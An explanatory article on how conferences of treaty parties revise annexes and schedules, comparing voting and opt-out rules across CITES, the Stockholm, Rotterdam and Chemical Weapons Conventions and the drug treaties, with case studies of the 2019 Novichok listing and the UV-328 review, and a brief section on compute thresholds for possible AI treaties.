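# Treaty annexes and schedules revised by a conference of the parties

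## What is a revisable treaty annex, and how does a listing work?

A revisable treaty annex is a list at the back of an international treaty that the parties, the states bound by the treaty, can change by an easier procedure than the one for the main text. Some treaties call it a schedule or an appendix. Listed items include nerve agents, pesticides, orchids, whale catch limits and amphetamines. A listing is a decision to add an item or move it to a stricter list. Under many treaties, the parties meet every year or every few years in a conference of the parties (COP), which takes decisions under the treaty and usually revises the list.

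### Main text and annex

The *Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species of Wild Fauna and Flora* (1973), or CITES, sets out duties in its main text and lists the species they apply to in its appendices. Trade in a species on Appendix I requires both an export permit and an import permit, and the importing state may grant its permit only if the specimen is not for primarily commercial use. The appendices now hold over 40,900 species, according to the *20th Meeting of the CITES Conference of the Parties* (2025), a summary by the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which reports on UN environmental talks. At that two-week meeting in Samarkand, the parties considered 50 listing proposals and added 77 species. When the parties listed the oceanic whitetip shark in Appendix I, the existing permit rules for that appendix applied to it, so no new ones were needed.

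Changing the permit rule itself would require a different process. One third of the parties must ask for an extraordinary meeting, two thirds of those voting must adopt the new wording, and then two thirds of all parties, or 124 of 185, must each deposit a formal acceptance. Acceptance usually means ratification, in which a state takes on a treaty obligation after completing its own constitutional process. In many countries that process involves parliament. Even after enough parties have accepted the amendment, it binds only those parties, so two versions of the treaty can be in force at the same time for years.

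If a party does nothing, a new CITES listing binds it after 90 days, while an amendment to the main text does not bind it at all. This default accounts for much of the difference between the two procedures, because most governments have no strong view on most species or most industrial chemicals.

Other treaties have different requirements for amending their main text. Amendments to the Stockholm Convention, which covers long-lasting toxic chemicals, need ratification by three quarters of the parties, according to the convention's *Amendments* page. That would be 140 of the present 186. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article XV* is stricter, requiring that a majority of all parties vote for the amendment, that no party vote against it, and that every state that voted in favour then ratify it. The *International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling* (1946) has an article on amending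 its Schedule but none on amending its main text.

The Basel Convention on hazardous waste gives a rough measure of how much faster annex changes can take effect than changes to the main text, because its parties have made both. They adopted the Ban Amendment, a change to the main text, in September 1995, and it entered into force in December 2019. In 2019 they adopted an annex change that brought certain plastic wastes under control, and it took effect on 1 January 2021. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *2025 Conferences of the Parties to the Basel, Rotterdam, and Stockholm Conventions* (2025) gives both sets of dates. The comparison is imperfect because the Ban Amendment stops a group of mostly rich countries from shipping hazardous waste to everyone else, which would have met resistance by either route. But controversy alone seems unlikely to explain why one change took 24 years and the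 other less than two.

An annex has the same legal status as the rest of its treaty, even though it is easier to amend. The whaling Schedule is an "integral part" of its convention. States limit what the quicker procedure can change. The whaling commission can use the Schedule to set seasons and catch limits, but not to restrict the number or nationality of factory ships or to allocate a quota to a particular ship. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the simplified procedure covers every change to the lists of chemicals, but not changes to the rules on challenge inspections, which one party can demand of another.

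### Proposal and expert review

A listing starts with a proposal. Under CITES, any party can make one, and the text must reach the secretariat, the treaty's permanent staff, at least 150 days before the conference. The secretariat then consults the other parties and circulates their answers at least 30 days before the meeting. Under the two older UN drug treaties, the *Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs* (1961) and the *Convention on Psychotropic Substances* (1971), either a party or the World Health Organization (WHO) can start the process by notifying the UN Secretary-General of a substance that may need control.

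Next comes expert review, which differs a lot between treaties. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime sets out the rules for drugs in *Scheduling Procedures Under the International Drug Control Conventions* (2020). Under the 1961 convention, the deciding body can only accept or reject what WHO recommends. Under the 1971 convention, WHO's assessment is final on medical and scientific questions, but the deciding body may also weigh economic, social and legal factors and go against the recommendation.

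The Stockholm and Rotterdam Conventions each have a standing review committee that recommends chemicals for listing. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives this job to officials and diplomats. The Director-General of the treaty's organisation has 60 days to assess the effects of a proposed change, and an Executive Council of 41 states has 90 days, counted from the same date, to recommend for or against it. CITES requires consultation, but its text gives no expert committee a veto. The whaling convention requires Schedule amendments to be based on scientific findings but does not specify whose.

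### The vote

Consensus means that a proposal is adopted if no delegation formally objects, even if some dislike it. A single objection blocks the proposal, however many parties support it. Under the Rotterdam Convention, which covers trade in hazardous chemicals, parties can add a chemical to the main list only by consensus, as the convention's *Amendments* page explains. This is why chrysotile asbestos was still off the list in 2025, although the parties had agreed that it met all the criteria.

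A supermajority is a required share of the vote above one half, usually two thirds or three quarters. Some treaties require the parties to seek consensus before voting. The parties to the Stockholm Convention may vote only as a last resort, and then need a three-quarters majority. Under Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the chair must delay a contested vote for 24 hours and seek agreement during that time. If there is still no consensus, a two-thirds majority is enough.

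Most of these treaties calculate the two-thirds majority from the parties "present and voting", which in CITES means those that cast a yes or a no, so abstentions are not counted. If 150 CITES parties are in the room and 45 abstain, 105 votes count and 70 are enough to adopt the listing, well under half of the full membership. The 1971 drug convention instead requires two thirds of all members of the deciding body, the Commission on Narcotic Drugs. The commission has 53 member states, so a proposal needs 36 votes in favour, and an abstention has the same effect as a no.

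The voting rule can decide whether a listing changes. In December 2020 the commission removed cannabis from the strictest schedule of the 1961 convention by 27 votes to 25, with one abstention (Commission on Narcotic Drugs, 2021). That treaty requires only a simple majority of those voting. Under the 1971 rule, 27 votes would have been nine too few.

CITES also lets any party add a species to Appendix III on its own, without a vote, to get other countries' help in enforcing a restriction it already has at home. Israel did so with a viper, *Daboia palaestinae*, and the listing took effect on 4 May 2023, according to the notice in the UK Government's *Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species of Wild Fauna and Flora* (2024).

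An objection, or opt-out, is a notice by which a party avoids being bound by an annex change that the others adopted. Under CITES, this is called a reservation, and a party that makes one counts as a non-party for trade in the species concerned. Under the 1971 drug convention, a party can opt out only partially. It must plead exceptional circumstances, give its reasons, and still apply a minimum set of controls, such as licences for manufacture and trade. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an "objection" to the Executive Council's recommendation instead sends the question to the full conference of the parties, and if the conference approves the change, it binds the objecting party too.

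### Notification, entry into force and national law

Under the Stockholm and Rotterdam Conventions, the depositary notifies the parties of the decision. A depositary is the government or official that keeps the original treaty and the record of which states have accepted what. The UN Secretary-General, who is the depositary of the 1971 drug convention, sends out the decisions taken under it. The United States is the depositary of the whaling convention, but the whaling commission notifies governments of changes to the Schedule. Switzerland is the depositary of CITES, and a party that wants to make a reservation writes to the Swiss government. Notification often starts the period for opting out, although under CITES that period starts at the end of the meeting.

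The wait before a change takes effect varies widely between treaties. A decision under the 1961 drug convention takes effect for each party on the day it receives the notice. A CITES listing takes effect after 90 days, and a decision under the 1971 convention after 180. A whaling amendment also takes effect after 90 days, unless a government objects in that time. An objection delays the amendment for every government by another 90 days, during which others can object too. Under the Rotterdam Convention, the conference sets the date in its decision. Under the Stockholm Convention, the parties have a year to opt out before a change takes effect. A change to the chemical weapons list takes roughly a year if nobody objects, which includes the Council's 90 days, another 90 for objections and a standard 180 before entry into force. The Novichok nerve agents were added to the list by this procedure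 in 2019.

When a state joins the Stockholm Convention, it can declare that a change to the lists of chemicals will bind it only once it ratifies that change. An undated list in *Amendments to Annexes A, B and C to the Stockholm Convention* names 20 countries that have done this, including China, India, Russia, Canada and Australia. Changes can therefore take effect later for these countries. One set of amendments entered into force generally on 18 December 2018 but for Canada on 1 August 2022, according to the Government of Canada's *Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants* (2022).

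A listing in force binds only governments. Smugglers and factory owners answer to national law, so each party has to turn the listing into rules that its own customs officers and courts can apply. CITES parties must penalise illegal trade or possession and provide for confiscation. They must also designate a Management Authority, which issues permits, and a Scientific Authority, which advises on whether trade would harm the species. The 1961 drug convention also requires its parties to take the necessary legislative and administrative measures. If a country is slow to make these rules, it can be late in applying a listing even when the conference adopted it quickly.

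### Seven lists compared

The table gives the rules for adding an item. In the Stockholm row, Annex A lists chemicals to eliminate, Annex B lists chemicals to restrict, and Annex C lists chemicals produced unintentionally.

| Treaty and list | What is listed | Who decides | Majority needed | Can a party opt out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention, Annex on Chemicals | Toxic chemicals and the ingredients for making them | All parties, by silence, on the Executive Council's recommendation; the full conference if any party objects | No objection within 90 days; at the conference, consensus or else two thirds of those present and voting | No |
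| Stockholm Convention, Annexes A, B and C | Persistent organic pollutants | COP | Consensus; as a last resort, three quarters of those present and voting | Yes, within one year; some parties are bound only if they ratify each change |
| Rotterdam Convention, Annex III | Hazardous chemicals whose export depends on the importing country's informed consent | COP | Consensus | No |
| CITES, Appendices I and II | Animal and plant species | COP | Two thirds of those present and voting | Yes, by a reservation within 90 days |
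| Whaling convention, Schedule | Protected species, seasons, closed waters, size and catch limits | International Whaling Commission, with one member per government | Three quarters of members voting | Yes, within 90 days, or longer once another government has objected |
| 1961 drug convention, Schedules I to IV | Narcotic drugs and preparations | Commission on Narcotic Drugs, on WHO's recommendation | Simple majority of members present and voting | No, but a party can ask the UN Economic and Social Council to review the decision |
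| 1971 drug convention, Schedules I to IV | Psychotropic substances | Commission on Narcotic Drugs, after WHO's assessment | Two thirds of all members (36 of 53) | In part, within 180 days; minimum controls still apply |

Every party has a vote in a COP, and every member government has one in the whaling commission, but at any given time most parties to the drug conventions have no seat on the 53-member commission that votes on their schedules.

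### Why the question arises for AI

An international rule on advanced AI would have to define which systems it covers, and the obvious definitions quickly go out of date. One option is a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which the rule applies. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers that can have a fractional part. Operations per second is a different measure, of how fast a chip works. Another option is a capability threshold, a described ability at which the rule applies, such as being able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon. If developers learn to train equally capable models with fewer operations, a compute threshold in a treaty's main text will miss systems it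 was meant to cover, and correcting it could take years of ratifications. Keeping the figure in an annex seems the natural fix, but no AI treaty has such an annex, so there are only proposals to examine so far.

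## How were Novichok agents added to the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2019?

On 27 November 2019 the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention added the Novichok nerve agents to the treaty's list of chemicals, the first change to the list since the treaty took effect in 1997. Soviet chemists had developed the Novichoks during the Cold War, but the diplomats who negotiated the list left them off it. The parties considered adding them only after someone used a Novichok in the English city of Salisbury in March 2018. It was already illegal to hold one as a weapon, so the benefit of listing them is not obvious.

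### What the schedules add to the ban

Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention defines chemical weapons by purpose, a rule called the general purpose criterion. It counts every toxic chemical as a weapon "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention", and only if the types and quantities fit those purposes does the exception apply. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against chemical weapons and law enforcement. For example, chlorine is a chemical weapon when a state drops it on a town, even though it is on no schedule and waterworks use it every day.

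The three schedules in the Annex on Chemicals exist so that the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the treaty's agency in The Hague, knows which chemicals to ask about and which sites to inspect. According to the annex, as reproduced in OPCW's *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1* (2019), the schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons".

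The negotiators sorted chemicals by toxicity, history of use in war and commercial usefulness, according to *Fundamental Provisions*, a guide from India's national authority for the treaty (NACWC). Schedule 1 covers chemicals with a record or high potential as weapons and little or no peaceful use, such as sarin, VX, mustard gas and ricin. Schedule 2 covers chemicals that pose a significant risk but have some commercial uses on a modest scale. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, which was used as a weapon in the First World War and is now used to make plastics. The Novichoks were added to Schedule 1, which has the strictest controls.

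The OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020) sets out what a Schedule 1 listing involves. A state may work with these chemicals at one small production plant, one site for protective purposes (such as testing masks or antidotes) and one or more sites for research, medicine or pharmaceuticals. It must give the OPCW the location and a detailed technical description of each site, at least 180 days before a new site starts work. Each year it files one declaration on the site's activities in the past year and another on those planned for the next. Inspectors visit, and the state and the OPCW conclude a facility agreement for the site. A state may send a Schedule 1 chemical only to another party, for the same permitted purposes and after both have notified the OPCW, and the recipient may not pass it on.

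In 2017, a government that kept a few hundred grams of a Novichok in a laboratory in order to kill people was already in breach of the treaty. But if it said the agent was for testing gas masks, the OPCW had no declaration to check that claim against and no routine right to visit. Since June 2020, the government has had to declare such a laboratory, and failing to do so is a breach whatever the agent is for.

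### Two proposals and two objections

The Salisbury attack on 4 March 2018 nearly killed Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter Yulia. Britain blamed Russia, which denied it. That summer, in nearby Amesbury, Charlie Rowley and Dawn Sturgess found a discarded perfume bottle. Sturgess sprayed her wrists from it, fell ill within 15 minutes and died nine days later (Costanzi and Koblentz, *Updating the CWC*, 2020). OPCW experts sent to help the British investigation confirmed the identity of the poison, which was on none of the schedules.

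On 16 October 2018 the United States, Canada and the Netherlands jointly proposed adding two families of Novichoks to Schedule 1. Six weeks later Russia proposed adding five groups of chemicals. Both proposals included the Salisbury agent, according to CWC Coalition's *The 24th Conference of States Parties* (2019), a daily conference report for a network of non-governmental groups.

Both proposals then followed the procedure in Article XV of the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Director-General, who heads the OPCW's staff, evaluated each one, and the Executive Council considered it. In each case one party objected to the outcome, so both proposals went to the Conference of the States Parties, this treaty's COP.

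Most of the dates below come from the preambles of the OPCW's two final decisions, *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) and *Changes to Schedule 1 of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019).

| Step | Time limit | Joint proposal | Russian proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal submitted | None | 16 October 2018 | 29 November 2018; revised 24 September 2019 |
| Director-General's evaluation | 60 days from receipt | 14 December 2018 | 29 January 2019 |
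| Executive Council's verdict | 90 days from receipt | 14 January 2019, in favour | 25 February 2019, not adopted |
| Objection | 90 days from receipt of the recommendation | 9 April 2019, by Russia | 9 April 2019, by Burundi |
| Decision by the Conference | Next session | 27 November 2019 | 27 November 2019 |
| Notification | None | 10 December 2019 | 10 December 2019 |
| Entry into force | 180 days from notification | 7 June 2020 | 7 June 2020 |

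The Director-General's evaluation of the joint proposal came on the 59th of the 60 days allowed, and the Council's recommendation came on the last of its 90 days. Russia objected 85 days later. Under Article XV, an objector does not have to give reasons. The Conference normally meets once a year, so the objection in April delayed the proposal until late November. A third of the members can call a special session, which might have shortened the wait. If nobody had objected, the Novichoks would have been on the list by about October 2019, some eight months earlier than they were.

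Many delegations in the Council were content with the first four groups in Russia's own proposal but doubted that the fifth met the criteria for Schedule 1, and the OPCW's staff had not found that it did. The proposal failed to get the 28 votes, two thirds of the Council's 41 members, that a decision on substance needs. Under Article XV a rejection also becomes final if nobody objects to it, but Burundi objected, which kept the proposal alive. Russia's objection on the same day stalled the other proposal, which had been about to succeed.

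### Why the two proposals passed together

Russia, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands held talks over the summer, with OPCW staff taking part. In September Russia submitted a new version of its proposal without the fifth group. This opened the way to a consensus, according to McLeish's chapter *Chemical arms control and disarmament*, from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. When the Conference opened on 25 November, many delegations supported adopting both proposals and none openly opposed it. Two days later the chair put the proposals forward together. No one asked for the floor, and the Conference adopted both with a single stroke of the gavel, to applause. The CWC Coalition's *Conclusion of the general debate and the Schedule amendment decision(s)* (2019) describes this as "one decision to take two decisions".

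Russia could not have vetoed the joint proposal, because the Conference can decide by a two-thirds vote when consensus fails. Members did so at the same session after Russia and China objected to the OPCW's 2020 budget, partly because it funded a team to identify who was behind chemical attacks in Syria. The United States asked for a roll-call vote. The budget needed 84 votes and, after the required 24-hour delay, passed by 106 to 19, with 17 abstentions.

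A vote on the Novichoks alone would probably have gone much the same way, and Russia would have been bound by the result because it had no right to opt out. It therefore had good reason to settle. Kimball, in *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*, describes the settlement as a trade in which Russia changed its position once other states had accepted the additions it had proposed. The Russian Foreign Ministry later said that Russia itself had "insisted upon" the listing.

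The other side's reasons for trading are less clear, since it very likely had the votes. Recent disputes probably played a part. In June 2018 the members had voted, over strong opposition, to let the OPCW name those responsible for chemical attacks, and later that year they failed to agree on a budget by consensus or on a final report for their five-yearly review. The schedules also rely mainly on what states declare about their own laboratories, so it was more useful to win a state's agreement than to outvote it.

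The trade also required little sacrifice from either side. Adding one entry to the list did not prevent adding another, so each side could have its own additions in full once the fifth group was removed. A dispute over a whale catch limit is harder to settle this way because the parties must agree on one number.

Adopting both proposals at once also meant that neither side had to trust the other to keep its word, as Russia would have had to if the Conference had adopted the joint proposal first. Because there were formally two decisions, each side kept its own preamble. The preamble to the decision on the joint proposal recalls Salisbury, Amesbury and "the loss of life" without naming a culprit, while the Russian one mentions neither place.

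The OPCW's staff merged the overlapping proposals into four new entries in Schedule 1. They then found that the Convention has a procedure for changing the list but no rules on when a state must declare a site that already works with a newly listed chemical. The original text had given states 30 days after joining to declare existing sites. Reasoning by analogy from the ordinary reporting calendar, the staff concluded that these declarations were due by 2 October 2020, nearly four months after the new entries took effect, though transfers had to be reported from the day the entries took effect.

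Each government also had to check whether its own legislation covered the new entries. The Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling* (2021) gives 5 February 2021 as the date of entry into force for Canada, one of the three proposers. This later date is hard to reconcile with a rule that binds all parties on the same day, but it may be when Canada finished its domestic steps.

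### What the new entries left out

In August 2020, less than three months after the change took effect, the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny collapsed on a flight in Siberia. In October, the OPCW confirmed that he had been poisoned with a Novichok-type agent. It resembled the newly listed agents but was not on the list, as Meduza's *OPCW confirms that Navalny was poisoned with a toxin resembling Novichok* (2020) reported.

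Costanzi and Koblentz, who had supported the 2019 additions, argued after this case that the parties should add a further family of Novichoks, to which the poison appears to belong. The 2019 decisions added finished agents to Schedule 1 but none of their precursors. The Australia Group, an informal association of governments that coordinate their export controls, did add Novichok precursors to its own list, but its controls bind only its members. Costanzi and Koblentz wanted both the convention's schedules and the Australia Group's list to cover these precursors by family.

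The gap in the schedules did not affect whether the poisoning was lawful. Arms Control Today's *Novichok Used in Russia, OPCW Finds* (2020) notes that the general purpose criterion forbids using any toxic agent as a weapon. But the gap does affect routine reporting. A laboratory that makes an unlisted Novichok does not have to declare it as a Schedule 1 chemical, so the OPCW is less likely to learn of it before someone uses it.

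### The 2021 decision, which listed nothing

Two years later the parties dealt with another group of chemicals without changing the schedules. These chemicals act on the central nervous system and can make people unconscious, and some are closely related to hospital anaesthetics. In 2002 Russian forces released such a substance into a Moscow theatre where gunmen were holding an audience captive, and 129 hostages died, according to the US State Department. The treaty permits toxic chemicals for "law enforcement", a term its negotiators deliberately left vague because they could not agree. Some governments feared that others would use this exemption to disguise weapons development.

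Australia, Switzerland and the United States spent years on a response, which led to OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021), adopted by the Conference on 1 December 2021. Under this decision, law enforcement is not a permitted purpose for spraying these chemicals as an aerosol. The Swiss government's *Understanding regarding the aerosolized use of central nervous system-acting chemicals* (2021) describes the effect as a ban on such spraying in national policing.

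This time the states did not reach consensus, and the decision passed by 85 votes to 10, according to Lokmat Times' *Nations vote 85-10 for ban on developing Aerosol nerve agents*, which quotes the State Department. OPCW's *Report of the Twenty-Sixth Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2021) records that 152 states attended, so 57 of them abstained or did not vote. The 85 states in favor were a large majority of those voting but fewer than half of the treaty's 193 members.

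Russia voted against the decision. Its envoy, Alexander Shulgin, complained to the news agency TASS that the decision did not specify which chemicals it covered, and said that there were about 10,000 such substances, many with uses in farming and medicine. This is a weak objection to the ban, since the decision concerns spraying people in the name of law enforcement, which farming and medicine do not require. It is a stronger point about verification, because without a list states have nothing to declare and inspectors have nothing to count, so other governments may learn of a programme only when someone uses the chemicals it produced.

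Listing these chemicals would have been awkward, though, because Schedule 1 is meant for chemicals with little or no peaceful use, and anaesthetics are used in medicine. New ones also keep appearing. In 2008, the OPCW's scientific advisers warned that faster drug discovery was turning up many compounds that act very selectively on the nervous system. A rule about the purpose and method of use covers future compounds as well as existing ones, without restricting their use in hospitals.

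No party appears to have proposed another change to the schedules since 2019. The agenda for the Executive Council's March 2026 session, in the OPCW's *Report of the 111th Session of the Executive Council* (2026), has no item on such a change. The members were occupied with a dispute about an unlisted poison. In February 2026, two years after Navalny died in an Arctic prison, Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden announced that samples from his body contained epibatidine, a toxin found in South American poison dart frogs. Russia replied that epibatidine falls outside the Convention, so the OPCW could not consider the matter, as Kyiv Post's *‘Absurd Insinuations’* reports.

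Article II defines chemical weapons to include any toxic chemical that someone uses to kill, so Russia's conclusion does not follow from epibatidine's absence from the three schedules. In March the five governments formally asked Russia for clarification through the Council, which kept the matter on its agenda.

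## What evidence does the Stockholm Convention require before it lists a chemical?

The Stockholm Convention controls persistent organic pollutants, which are toxic chemicals that break down slowly, build up in living things and travel far from where people release them. Governments adopted it in 2001 with 12 chemicals on its lists, including the insecticide DDT. Any chemical that a party proposes adding must pass three stages of expert review before the COP decides whether to list it. The review takes years but rarely ends in refusal. By October 2025 the COP had listed all 22 pollutants that the reviewers had recommended, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *21st Meeting of the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee* (2025).

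### Three lists and one committee

The treaty text, *Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants (POPs)* (Secretariat of the Stockholm Convention, 2020), sets different duties for each list. Parties must stop making and using the chemicals in Annex A, except for uses the annex exempts. They may keep using those in Annex B, but only for stated purposes. DDT is in Annex B because some countries still spray it against insects that carry disease.

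Annex C covers chemicals that form by accident, such as dioxins from waste incinerators. Governments cannot ban a by-product as they ban a pesticide, so parties must keep reducing releases and, where feasible, end them. Each party draws up an action plan and requires new plants of the most polluting types to use the best available techniques. A chemical can be in two annexes. Hexachlorobenzene is in Annex A because companies have manufactured it and in Annex C because it also forms during burning.

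The Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee (POPRC) examines every proposal. Governments nominate its 31 members, all specialists in assessing or managing chemicals, and the COP appoints them. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, Africa and the Asia-Pacific region have eight seats each, the Western European and Others Group seven, Latin America and the Caribbean five, and Central and Eastern Europe three. Members are supposed to speak as experts, not for their governments. Companies, campaign groups and other governments can attend as observers and argue their case, but they usually have to leave when the members draft the final wording.

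The committee must seek consensus, but if that fails, it can decide by a two-thirds majority of the members voting. It used such votes to advance the pesticide endosulfan through all three stages between 2008 and 2010, and has mostly avoided voting since.

### Annex D: the screening criteria

At the first stage, the committee checks the chemical against four criteria in Annex D, and the chemical must meet all four. Three of the criteria have numerical thresholds.

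| Criterion | Numerical test | Other ways to meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Half-life above two months in water, or above six months in soil or sediment | Evidence that the chemical is otherwise persistent enough to justify considering it |
| Bioaccumulation | Concentration factor above 5,000 in aquatic species or, if there are no such data, a log Kow above 5 | Other reasons for concern, such as high toxicity or build-up in other species; monitoring data from living things |
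| Long-range transport | Half-life in air above two days, for a chemical that moves significantly through air and whose case rests on its properties or on models | Worrying levels measured far from any source; monitoring data showing that it may have travelled by air, water or migratory species |
| Adverse effects | None | Evidence of harm to health or the environment; toxicity data that indicate potential for damage |

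A half-life is the time in which half of a substance breaks down. If a chemical's half-life in soil is exactly six months, a quarter of it will remain after a year. A concentration factor of 5,000 means that the chemical's concentration in a fish is 5,000 times that in the surrounding water. Log Kow, a laboratory substitute for this factor, measures how a chemical divides between water and octanol, an oily liquid that behaves somewhat like body fat. A value of 5 means that the concentration is 100,000 times higher in the octanol than in the water.

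The criteria in the right-hand column leave a lot to judgement, and the treaty requires the committee to apply them in "a flexible and transparent way". The European Union's proposal to list the pesticide chlorpyrifos depended on that flexibility. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *17th Meeting of the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee* (2022) gives chlorpyrifos's concentration factors in fish as 440 to 5,100, almost entirely below the cut-off. The EU argued that even moderate build-up of such a toxic chemical is a serious concern.

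The Indian and Chinese members objected that chlorpyrifos breaks down quickly in air, and models did not predict that it would travel far. But researchers had found it in Arctic wildlife. The chair pointed out that the tests for transport are separated by "or", so meeting one is enough, and the committee let the proposal proceed. In practice, a chemical can qualify by meeting the numerical thresholds, but missing one does not rule it out.

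If the committee is not satisfied, it sets the proposal aside. The party can resubmit it and, if the committee rejects it again, take the matter to the COP, which may overrule the committee. *Summary of the 16th Meeting of the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee* (Kohler and Templeton, 2021) describes a long-running complaint about this stage. Members often argue for passing a chemical on thin evidence because the next stage is stricter. Critics answer that once a chemical has passed, it is almost certain to be listed eventually. As of January 2021, the committee had never concluded that a nominated chemical did not warrant global action.

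That record might mean that the review is too lenient, or that governments propose only strong candidates. The stricter stage does cause long delays. The committee spent about ten years on short-chain chlorinated paraffins, a group of industrial chemicals, before it recommended listing them.

### Annex E: the risk profile, and Annex F: the cost of control

At the second stage, the committee writes a risk profile under Annex E. It has to decide whether the chemical is likely, as a result of its long-range transport, to cause significant harm to health or the environment, "such that global action is warranted". This is harder to show than what Annex D requires, because the harm must be significant and must result from the transport, so damage next to the factory is not enough.

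The profile covers production, uses, releases, toxicity, monitoring data and exposure, locally and far away. An estimate from log Kow is no longer enough to show bioaccumulation. The committee needs a factor based on measurements, unless it judges that monitoring data can take its place. Harm to either health or the environment is sufficient, as the convention's legal officer confirmed in 2021 when members asked.

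The committee formally considers economics only at the third stage, when it prepares a risk management evaluation under Annex F. The evaluation compares the feasibility and cost of different ways to control the chemical. It also covers whether substitutes exist, how well they work and whether they are safe, as well as the effects on farming, public health and waste disposal. The committee uses this evaluation to recommend an annex for the chemical and any exemptions.

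The order is meant to stop the cost of a ban from influencing the judgment of whether a chemical is dangerous. Members do not always keep to it. In 2022 the Indian member asked for more information on the economic effects of controlling Dechlorane Plus, a flame retardant, while the committee was still working on the chemical's risk profile. The information considered under Annex F also depends on what governments and companies choose to submit. In 2025 the Finnish member complained that some countries had looked into their own uses of a chemical only after the committee had recommended listing it, and had then asked the COP for exemptions that nobody had reviewed.

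### The rule on scientific certainty

At the second stage, the committee must find that significant harm is likely, but the harm need not be proven. Article 8 states: "Lack of full scientific certainty shall not prevent the proposal from proceeding." It sets no numerical threshold for how likely the harm must be. It also requires the COP to make the final decision "in a precautionary manner".

The review of Dechlorane Plus shows how much the Convention's requirements leave to judgment. In January 2021 the scientific committee's members agreed that the chemical was persistent, built up in wildlife and travelled far. They disagreed about whether it was harmful, because there were few studies and some had used high doses. Japan wanted more reliable data. China argued that precaution was a matter for the parties, not a scientific committee, but the legal officer replied that the paragraph on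 precaution does relate to the committee's work. Most members wanted to go ahead, but the chair was unwilling to hold a vote, and the committee put the decision off for a year.

In January 2022 it nearly did so again, but the Norwegian member tabled an alternative decision that relied on the certainty rule, and the committee adopted it. In the decision, the committee acknowledged that the toxicity data are limited and asked a working group to look for more. The Austrian and Danish members had their reservations recorded.

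The rule did not have the same effect in October 2025, when the committee considered brominated dioxins, close relatives of the dioxins already in Annex C. Many members wanted to move to the next stage, and the chair reminded the meeting of the rule. But the members from India, China and the Maldives said the evidence did not convince them, and the committee deferred its decision. A member can avoid the rule by calling the evidence insufficient rather than just uncertain. As long as the committee prefers not to vote, a few such members can delay a decision.

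### UV-328 and the plastic debris dispute

UV-328 is an additive that protects plastics and coatings from sunlight. Switzerland proposed it for Annex A in May 2020, according to the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee's *UV-328 Risk Management Evaluation*. It was the first candidate without any fluorine, chlorine or bromine, as Food Packaging Forum's *UV-328, PFCAs, chlorinated paraffins move closer to global restrictions* (2022) noted.

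The committee had little difficulty with three of the four screening criteria for UV-328. Studies had measured concentration factors above 5,000, and the chemical had affected the liver and kidneys of rats that ate it. The case for persistence combined several kinds of evidence, and in the later risk profile the committee inferred a half-life above six months from data on a similar compound in sediment.

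Transport to remote regions was hard to show because UV-328 is not expected to travel through the air as a gas. Switzerland argued that it travels on fine airborne particles, citing model results and detections in remote places. Because there were few measurements in air, Switzerland added a second route to its argument. Manufacturers put UV-328 into plastic, and some of the plastic ends up in the sea. Currents carry it to remote regions, and seabirds swallow it and absorb the additive. Researchers had already found UV-328 in preen oil, which birds spread on their feathers.

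The dispute was partly legal, because Annex D refers to transport "via air, water or migratory species" and does not mention plastic. Andreas Buser, who presented the Swiss proposal, said that the annex does not define transport via water, and that drifting litter is beyond human control and so is part of the environment. Others compared the litter to migratory animals, which also carry pollutants across borders. One government observer objected to rewriting the criteria through "modernization of precedent" and said that only a formal amendment could change them. An industry observer feared that any plastic additive would now qualify.

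The fear that many additives would qualify for listing seems exaggerated. A committee member pointed out that an additive would still have to meet the other three criteria, and an academic observer added that a chemical that broke down easily would not survive the journey. Buser's reading of "water" is also reasonable, since the wording does not distinguish natural carriers from man-made ones. The drafters probably did not have plastic litter in mind, as the observer who wanted an amendment argued, but the text they agreed on is broad.

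The European Chemical Industry Council, a trade association, said that UV-328 had been on the market for decades in many products, which made it hard to tell long-range transport from regional transport, and called transport by plastic debris speculative. Shige Takada of Tokyo University of Agriculture and Technology answered with studies from Tokyo Bay, where pieces of plastic between one and five millimetres across were moving out to the open ocean rather than staying in the coastal sediment. Andrade, Glüge and Scheringer (2021), who also count plastic debris as an additional transport route, warned that absence of evidence is often mistaken for evidence of absence when nobody routinely monitors a chemical.

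The committee decided in January 2021 that UV-328 met the screening criteria, and a year later Switzerland had a stronger case. A new study had found that the seabirds with high levels of UV-328 had plastic in their stomachs, while their prey did not contain matching levels, which makes plastic the likely source. Other results showed that UV-328 leaches out of plastic very slowly, so a fragment could still contain it after drifting a long way. US observers, who had called this route highly speculative in 2021, now agreed with Britain that it was plausible.

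China's member objected that the studies showing harm had used high concentrations, and a Chinese observer said it was too early to conclude that long-range transport was causing any harm. This objection was harder to answer because Annex E requires a link between long-range transport and harm, and finding a chemical in a remote seabird does not show that it has hurt the bird. Switzerland replied that an EU assessment had established toxicity to humans and that the data from birds in remote areas showed an effect on the environment.

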